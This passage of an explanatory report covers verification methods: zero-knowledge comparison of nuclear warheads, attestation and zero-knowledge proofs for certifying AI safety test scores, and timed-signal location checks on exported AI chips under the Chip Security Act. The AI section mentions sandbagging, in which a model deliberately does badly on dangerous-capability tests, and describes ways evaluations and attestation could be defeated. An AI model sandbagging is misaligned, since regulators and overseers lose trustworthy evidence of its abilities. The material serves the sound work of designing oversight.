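The calculation assumes that a mismatch is always detected. If one mismatch in ten passes by chance, the cheat escapes detection in one round with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and in all five rounds about 5% of the time. Testing more objects together reduces the cheat's chances. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that with ten objects, including the reference, the cheat's best strategy succeeds 19% of the time in one round. Two such rounds would reduce this to below 4%.

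But repeating the test also creates more false alarms. If a genuine warhead fails 1% of tests by chance, an honest owner has about a 39% chance of at least one failure in 50 tests. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues add in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015) that each failure can expose part of the preload, and therefore part of the design. They wrote the report for a panel that met at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to review the protocol.

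### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They preloaded the detectors to match this pattern, then tested an identical pattern and four fakes, measuring each ten times.

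They combined the deviations at the seven detectors into a score, which should average about seven for an identical object.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance of a deviation this large if the object were identical |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | under 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube added | 133 | under 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | about 3 in 10 quadrillion |
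| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The first three fakes clearly failed. Whether the fourth fails depends on the threshold the parties choose. If they reject any object with a deviation that a genuine one would show less than 5% of the time, the fourth fails, but so will about one in 20 genuine objects. If they set the threshold at 1%, it passes. More measurements would better distinguish fakes from genuine objects, but the parties would still have to choose a threshold.

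The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle without showing that the method works on warheads. Evidence about plutonium came from simulations. Glaser and colleagues simulated an earlier version of the method and found that removing 800 grams of plutonium from a weapon's core would show up clearly.

### Where the genuine warhead comes from

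If the method works on real weapons, disclosure becomes a much smaller obstacle, because the inspector can examine the result of a successful test without seeing anything secret. The harder negotiations would then be about where the reference warhead came from and who has had custody of it and the instrument since.

The protocol shows only that objects match. Marleau and colleagues note that all the objects a state declares could be identical empty containers. They saw no way to do without an authenticated reference warhead, and the protocol's inventors agree that the protocol needs one. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in a talk also titled *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, call these references "golden warheads".

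An inspector can get a reference warhead by picking one from a deployed missile. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to fill them with dummies, although it could plant a few before an inspection. Marleau and colleagues suggest choosing several warheads from a large missile field and checking that they match. Suppose that 10 of 100 missiles carry identical fakes and the inspector picks five at random. The chance that all five are fakes is C(10, 5)/C(100, 5), or about 1 in 300,000. If the five include both real and fake warheads, they should fail the comparison. Random selection can therefore provide much of the evidence that a reference warhead is genuine, provided that a government lets a rival's inspectors choose from its working missiles.

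The reference must be available at every later inspection. The inspector can't take it away and can't rely on the owner alone not to swap it, so the parties would need seals and shared monitoring for as long as the treaty lasted. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that used slower neutrons and a physical filter to conceal the design, but still relied on comparison with a genuine reference.

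### Who controls the instrument

As the Sandia panel understood the protocol, the owner holds the instrument and runs the measurement. An inspector who cannot check the equipment has little reason to believe that any measurement is taking place. Philippe and colleagues would let the inspector take some detectors from the batch home to test, monitor the neutron beam independently, and retest selected detectors afterwards. Bubble detectors are easier to authenticate than a computer, but the two sides must still agree on who makes them and how both will guard them.

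The owner also risks revealing the warhead's design. If the beam stopped too early, the preload would remain visible, and if it never started, the inspector would see a complete negative image of the warhead. Small misalignments could leak information gradually over many inspections.

Glaser and Goldston propose photographing the detectors after the test without developing the film. The owner examines the detectors in private and, if they reveal nothing secret, releases them for the inspector to compare with the photographs. The film works like a cryptographic commitment, fixing the result before the inspector sees it. However, Marleau and colleagues warn that letting the owner withhold results undermines much of what the inspector gained from the random choice. A cheating owner could blame a failed test on misalignment and refuse to release the result.

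Deciding who needs to be convinced is also a political matter. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof typically convinces only the person checking it, because an outsider cannot tell whether the two participants faked the exchange. A treaty's other members might want assurance that an inspection was not faked, but they would have to take part in it or trust those who did.

### Warheads outside the inspection

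Even a perfect test of every declared warhead would not detect one hidden elsewhere. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but leave it aside, and Persbo and Bjorningstad doubt that any inspection could confirm that a state had declared all its warheads. The parties would also have to decide whether the limit covered short-range weapons and those in storage.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to let states track declared warheads without revealing sensitive operational data. A state could still leave a warhead out of its declarations, and finding it would take intelligence or inspections beyond the declared sites.

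No arms control treaty has used the zero-knowledge protocol. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* describes the search for an optimal method as still incomplete after decades of research. The nuclear powers also have not agreed to a treaty that would need such a method. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the Center for Global Security Research (2026) summarises the American position that its expiry requires a move beyond older arms control concepts. If a successor treaty counts warheads, its negotiators will have a promising way to compare them, but they will still have to agree on which warhead to trust as the reference.

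## Proving that a model passed a test

A regulator or a rival state may want evidence that an AI model has passed a safety test. The developer will not want to share the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, because anyone who copied them would have the model. The tester will want to keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to answer them. As in the inspection of a nuclear warhead, both sides want the result of a measurement without revealing what went into it.

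Outsiders usually have to trust the developer to report a model's test score accurately. Remote attestation instead gives them a report signed by the chip that ran the test, and a zero-knowledge proof gives them mathematical evidence that a particular model produced particular answers.

### Remote attestation

Attestation, like cryptographic commitments, relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from data. Changing one character of a program gives it a completely different hash, so someone who knows the hash of an approved program can check whether a program is the approved one without reading it.

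1. At the factory, the maker places a secret key in the chip, which never releases it. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the chip hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on until the testing software has loaded.
3. The chip keeps a running record of these hashes. Each new hash *m* changes the record from *R* to H(*R*, *m*), where H is the hash function.
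4. The verifier sends the machine a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip signs the record and the random number with its secret key.
6. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key and the certificate with the maker's public key, then compares the record with the value that the approved software should produce.

Software can add to the record but cannot reset it while the machine is running, so a program that has altered the system cannot restore the approved value. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report made when the machine was running the approved software. The comparison in the last step is useful only if the verifier knows what the approved software does, so its developers would normally publish the code for anyone to rebuild and hash.

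### A trial on a small model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used attestation to run safety tests. Under their protocol, an auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and the scoring code. A protected area of a processor, called an enclave, then starts up and produces an attestation report that identifies its software and a new encryption key. The developer and the auditor check the report, then use the key to encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can read them.

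The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall score and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. This statement goes into a public log. A customer can later use the model through another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

An experiment on Amazon's cloud tested this method with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests to compare the enclave with ordinary processor cores and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models. Speed is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

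| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU, but the protection accounted for only a factor of 2.2. The rest came from running the model without a GPU, because Amazon's enclaves did not support GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold on GPUs with confidential computing. In mid-2025, they reported that this protection did not yet extend across several GPUs, which a frontier model needs.

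The compressed model in the enclave also scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge questions than the uncompressed one. The protocol can certify that the developer made the compressed model from the uncompressed one, but this does not show that the two behave alike, and a regulator would care most about the one that customers use.

### Trusting the chip maker

With attestation, the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's account of the score. It must instead trust that the chip maker kept no copies of the secret keys and certified only genuine chips, that the factory built the chip as designed, and that the chip's built-in software has no serious flaws. Attestation checks all depend on the maker's own key, which is the root of trust.

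In the Cambridge trial, Amazon made the chips and ran the data centre. A business customer might accept that, but rival governments would find it harder to, because a chip maker is subject to the law of its own country. Chinese officials checking an American model on American chips would be relying on a company that the US government could compel to help it cheat.

Nobody can fully check a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A verifier could destroy a random sample and infer the condition of the rest, but this works poorly for tests because a developer needs only one altered chip to produce a false result. If 1% of the 10,000 chips in a data centre had been altered, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With only one altered chip, the chance would fall to 1%. The verifier would do better to choose at random which machine runs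 the test, just as an inspector might choose a reference warhead from a missile field.

Another weakness is physical access, which researchers have used to break the guarantees of commercial confidential computing. A company renting space in someone else's data centre can hope that the operator will not attempt this, but a state being checked in its own data centre always has physical access. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post from August 2026, points out that the protection declared for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

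The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a similar view in its March 2026 *Summary* of its verification research. It expects minimal versions of secure testing to be available soon but warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, and it wants an international agreement to prevent this. Its doubts about the chips are more credible because it has good reason to hope that verification works.

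One remedy is to run the same test on chips from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that each party could then choose which attestation to believe, but that a single broken system could leak the developer's model or the test. If the verifier requires all the results to agree, adding makers makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of three makers' systems, independently of the others. The chance of a forged result is then 0.1³, or 0.1%, while the chance that at least one system leaks the secrets is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

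Harack and colleagues propose running sensitive checks in a data centre that the rival states have verified together, to avoid relying on ordinary commercial machines.

### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed using such proofs to certify test scores. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, runs the committed model on the test, and attaches a proof that this model gave these answers.

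To make the proof, the developer's software records every intermediate value in the calculation and produces equations that hold only if each step is correct. The verifier can then test these equations at random instead of repeating the calculation.

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), so matrix multiplication is a good example. Suppose that the developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The verifier can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

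*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If *C* is correct, the two sides always match. If *C* has a single wrong entry in its second column, they match only when the second number in *r* is zero. If that number can take two billion values, the chance of a match is one in two billion. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the matrices stay hidden behind commitments, and further cryptography lets the verifier confirm the equation without seeing them. The random numbers come from hashing the developer's commitments, so the developer cannot choose them freely and the verifier does not have to be present. Solberg (2026) calculates an error probability of about 2^−103 for *Sable*, a related system described below. This is the same as the chance that an owner cheating in the warhead protocol would win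 103 coin tosses in a row.

The developer has to run the model to produce the proof, so it sees the test questions. The tester can withhold them until the developer has committed to its weights, so that the developer can't train that model on them. But the developer can train its next model on them, so the tester can't reuse them. An enclave can keep both the model and the test secret if its chip is secure.

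### How close the proofs are to frontier models

Zero-knowledge proofs have become much faster. An older system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released FlashProve, which it had tested on a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

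Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

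At that speed, a test with 1,000 requests of this length would take under three hours to prove on one chip. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figure in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). VerInf would have taken more than a year and a half to prove the same test.

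Solberg's Sable proves that Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, processed 4,096 tokens correctly. Generating the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6 cents. But the proof is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a proof that checks only a sample of the calculation, and reports using it on a 70-billion-weight model, though only in a single run.

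Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, about 750 English words, is enough for a multiple-choice question but far too low for a test in which a model works on a software project for hours. The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

The proofs cover a modified version of the model. AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers in a way that can vary with the order of the calculations. FlashProve and Sable replace it with exact arithmetic on whole numbers. FlashProve also assumes that the model always picks its highest-scoring next token, but commercial services often choose among likely tokens at random.

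Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's preferred tokens at every position. A provider could therefore fail the strict check without having swapped the model. It could avoid this by serving customers the whole-number version, with some loss of quality. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test.

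Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project by an independent researcher, proposes proving random samples of the ordinary floating-point calculation, with an allowance for rounding. This avoids the modified model but requires someone to decide how much bad computation to tolerate. If a provider corrupts a fraction *σ* of the work, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is

(1 − *σ*)^*k*.

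Under Song's default limit, a provider could skip just under half of the work in every reply and still pass. Checking to that limit takes 315 samples across three parts of the calculation. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples, and each proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that the default catches the common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model. That may be adequate for a customer who wants value for money, but a rival state would probably want a stricter limit. Song's prototype is also still small-scale, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

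A proof that needs no trusted chip still needs trusted software. Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that its protocol is sound. But it does not promise that its paper, the protocol checked in Lean and the code that runs all match, so a person has to compare them. Governments can check this software more easily than they can check chips, because each can read the published code, or write its own checker, without destroying anything. When the parties have little trust in each other, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* still treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" and favors re-examining records on isolated machines.

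### Which model the result covers

A test result is useful to the public only if the tested model is the one in service. The report from the *AViD Workshop 2026*, run by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful. Developers have their own reasons to want this proof, since it could also reveal tampering by an employee or intruder.

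A provider could prove a random sample of its replies, chosen after it had answered, instead of proving every one. If it proved one in 1,000, an overhead of 72 times would add only about 7% to its GPU time. The provider would still have to serve a version of the model that the proof system could handle.

Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof can rule out the existence of another model. A developer could have one model tested, offer it to the public and use a more capable one internally. Arms control has the same problem with undeclared warheads, but it is probably worse for AI because weights are easier to copy and hide. Finding the other model would take inspections, intelligence or people inside the company.

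Hashes are also a problem when developers update a model, because any change to the weights changes the hash, whether the update corrects a minor fault or gives the model a dangerous new ability. Requiring a new test after every change would make routine maintenance slow and expensive. If a regulator exempted minor changes, it would need some way other than the hash to decide which changes were minor.

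### Choosing the test and the pass mark

In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, an auditor and a regulator choose the test. Two rival states have no common regulator, and each would have reason to suspect a test the other chose. If the questions are secret, the developer also has to trust that they measure what the tester claims and that the score will not depend on something unrelated to safety.

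Even a tester with no ulterior motive may not know what to ask. MIRI says that the science of evaluating AI models is at an early stage and that, as of 2026, the models' abilities are outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. An attested report would accurately record the low score but would not show that the model had underperformed on purpose. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluation.

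The choice of pass mark can also decide the result. In the Cambridge trial, the compressed model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts and the uncompressed one to 2.6%. On 500 prompts, this is a difference of about one reply. With a pass mark of 2.5%, the compressed model would pass and the original would fail, although the trial gives no real evidence that either is safer.

Repeating a test also raises the chance of passing by luck. Suppose that a model gives toxic replies to 3% of prompts in the long run. It has about a 26% chance of giving no more than 12 in a test of 500, which would meet the 2.5% pass mark. If the developer can make five attempts with fresh prompts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. Each passing result would be genuine. A public log of every attempt would expose this tactic, but the regulator would still have to decide how many failures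 to allow.

A valid proof that a model passed a poor test can be less useful than an honest report that it passed a good one. If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a poor test catches 60% of them, the other 80 pass. If all 800 safe models pass too, about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous, even if every result comes with a valid proof.

Now suppose a better test catches 95% of dangerous models but comes without a proof, and developers lie about 10% of failures. Ten dangerous models pass and developers misreport another 19, so only 3.5% of models reported as passing are dangerous. In this example, the poor test with a proof is the better choice only if developers would lie about more than 37% of failures. A regulator dealing with companies that face heavy penalties for fraud might reasonably expect less lying than that and spend its money on better tests first. Rival states may expect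 more lying, so the proof would be more useful to them.

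## Location checks on exported AI chips

It is easier to check where a chip is than what the model running on it can do. The United States does not let companies sell its most advanced AI chips to China, but many get there anyway. Smuggling usually begins with a legal sale, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, defends a proposed tracking law in *The Chip Security Act* and cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

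The seller and the US government have mostly had to take the customer's word for where the chips are after delivery, but a location check would give them evidence.

### Timing a reply

A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs and returns it, as in remote attestation, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms) and have to travel both ways, so if the reply takes *T* milliseconds, the chip is at most

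200 × *T*/2 = 100*T* km

from the server. A reply after 2 ms puts the chip within 200 km, and a reply after 10 ms puts it within 1,000 km.

The chip is usually closer than this limit, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time. Every millisecond spent signing adds 100 km to the radius. Someone trying to cheat could use a microwave link, which carries signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

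This precision is enough in some places but not in others. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 ms to answer a server in Singapore by fibre, or 17 ms by microwave. A reply within 10 ms rules out mainland China. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a single server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to show that a chip had not crossed it. Using several servers helps narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), which would require a reply within 0.8 ms if only one server were used.

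Without the signature, any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place. A smuggler's relay near the server would save no time, because it would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signature. But a smuggler who had extracted the chip's secret key could beat the test by having a computer near the server sign for a chip in Shenzhen.

*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that software-only location checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

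### What a slow reply means

A chip's owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so the test can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. A reply after 100 ms places the chip within 10,000 km of the server, so it could be in Shanghai or on a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that such a wide range of possible locations could itself alert regulators to tampering. Such a result would justify a closer look but would not prove smuggling.

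Some chips will not respond to a location check because they are switched off in a warehouse or installed in a data centre that has no outside connection for security reasons. Suppose regulators monitor 100,000 chips and 0.1% miss any given check for innocent reasons. Regulators would then have to account for 100 missing responses each round. A missing shipment of 10,000 chips would stand out, but 50 stolen chips could easily pass for faults. Waiting would help regulators tell the two apart, since a faulty chip should respond again after repair, but it would also give smugglers more time.

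IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests checking chips' locations with timed signals first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. A video tour is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake.

US prosecutors allege that a smuggling ring diverted about $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. Inspectors would have a good chance of exposing an empty replica if they had each machine sign a random number with a real chip's key, which the replica could not do.

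### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a House version a week later. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the House bill would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them.

The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. It originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 allowed a year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes.

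The requirement had changed by June, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce accept any of the methods below, or another that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

| Method | Whom or what the US government must trust | How a cheat could defeat it |
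|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | The inspectors, and their access to the site | Replica servers, or moving chips before a scheduled visit |
| Sworn statement that all chips are accounted for | The company making the statement | Lying |
| Timed signal to a landmark server | The chip's key and software, and whoever runs the server | Extracting the key, or blaming a fault for a missing reply |

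Accepting a sworn statement still requires most of the trust that a technical check would replace. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let only companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, make one. The June 2026 amendment adds any other entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The law would thus offer a technical check to customers the US government distrusts, while letting those it trusts use the easier sworn statement.

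The amendment also addresses the weakness of timed signals. It would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. An unexplained missing signal would then have to be reported even though it does not prove diversion. The March version required this rule, but under the June text the final regulations "may include" it.

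Supporters sometimes describe the bill as more restrained than its text is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The amendment provides only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require them. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem, but the amendment lets the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user.

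By July 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill was set to include the Chip Security Act. House and Senate leaders later agreed to keep the Act in the final package, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed signed off on 3 December, according to reporter Maggie Eastland. Her sources said the Act had changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on the package, so the details in the June amendment could still change.

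### What Nvidia said it could do

Chipmakers argued that Congress was legislating for technology that did not yet work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and said that rushing to require them could undermine foreign trust in American chips (SIA 2026).

Nvidia had taken a similar position in private. Former congressional staff said the company told them in 2025 that tracking would take entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises reporting by Semafor.

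By contrast, Representative Bill Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposal in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a co-sponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone would be weak evidence.

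In December 2025, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips across many data centres. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The software can estimate which country a chip is in from the time messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says the program cannot disable a chip or change how it works.

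Customers could at first decline to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it unlikely to stop smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November it said it would also require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States, known as neoclouds, to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

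This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. It is less certain that they can withstand a determined smuggler. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location methods can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. Fleet Intelligence may not resolve that uncertainty soon. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the tool includes cryptographic attestation for Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia has also given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

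Cost is a weaker objection. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest of the permitted methods, according to Infobae's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer gives a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers alone, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. Using existing cloud servers might cost less.

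The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the law to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly to employ the equivalent of ten more people. Even the highest of these figures is far smaller than the estimated value of the smuggled chips, but none of them includes the sales that American companies might lose if foreign buyers object to being tracked.

### Beijing's objections

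On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. In its notice, the regulator mentioned calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and in August its chief security officer wrote that building them in "would be a gift to hackers". Also in August, the press reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

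According to Transformer, the American bill fuelled the Chinese concerns. This is plausible given what the notice said, but it does not show that fear of tracking determined what China bought. Beijing also wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and a security warning about a foreign product serves that aim whether or not it is sincere.

Security concerns alone do not easily explain China's later purchases. In January 2026, with the Chip Security Act still before Congress, Beijing allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the first Chinese orders had started to appear by March. If Beijing had believed that the H20 contained a backdoor, it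 would have had reason to suspect the H200 as well. It may have judged the risk acceptable for commercial work, or never thought it serious.

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and said that China was trying to build its own chips. That may explain the lack of orders, but Bessent was defending his own government's policy and offered no evidence about Chinese buyers' motives. Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling the H200 under licence in China, so sales figures no longer measure Chinese demand alone.

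Nvidia's denial that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches was probably true, and a location check based on a timed signal needs neither. But the Chinese government had no good way to check. Nvidia writes the software built into its chips and is subject to American law, so a Chinese buyer has to trust that no future update will add a backdoor or kill switch. The US government worries that foreign buyers will break their promises once the chips have left its control, and the Chinese government has a similar worry about Nvidia.

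### A check that runs one way

The Chip Security Act would require location checks only on chips outside the United States. The June amendment exempts those inside the country, so Chinese officials would learn nothing about American data centres. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the methods, vary them by region or company, and decide which countries, beyond those already under an American arms embargo, count as destinations of concern. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and national security, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Foreign buyers could comment on the regulations, but neither they nor their governments would have a vote.

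Location checks on exported chips are one-sided, whereas the nuclear treaties let each side watch the other. The checks are one-sided because the United States designs the chips that others want and uses that position to enforce its own export rules. The technology would allow mutual checks, since a server run by a neutral body could time replies from chips in Virginia as easily as from chips in Malaysia. China has not agreed to the export rules, so evidence that a buyer is following them would not make an agreement between the United States and China easier to trust.

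The Act could even make an arms control agreement harder to reach. Beijing has repeatedly denounced it and two other export bills as efforts to weaponise trade and technology, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If Chinese officials first encounter location checks as a way to keep chips from China, they may be slower to accept the same technique in an arms control agreement. But Rehman argues that records of where exported chips are could be very useful for verifying a later treaty. They would give negotiators a partial inventory, although it would leave out American data centres and Chinese-made chips.

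The check would reduce Washington's need to trust customers about where a chip is, but it would not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia whose chips pass every location test. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced rules to restrict such remote access. The rules will need checks on customers' identities as well as on the machines.

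Location checks shift some of the remaining trust from the customer to Nvidia, which sells the chips, runs the tracking service and would help report violations. Nvidia's record gives the US government reason for caution. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of the chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Bloomberg later reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia had disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even if the gap has an innocent explanation, a location check cannot find chips missing from the list of those to be checked.

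### What foreign buyers accept

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia that enrol in Fleet Intelligence get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Many will probably accept these terms, but their acceptance is weak evidence that they trust the software. Transformer observes that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, remains far behind in quality and scale. Buyers who object to tracking therefore have few alternatives, and they could become less willing to accept it as Chinese chips improve.

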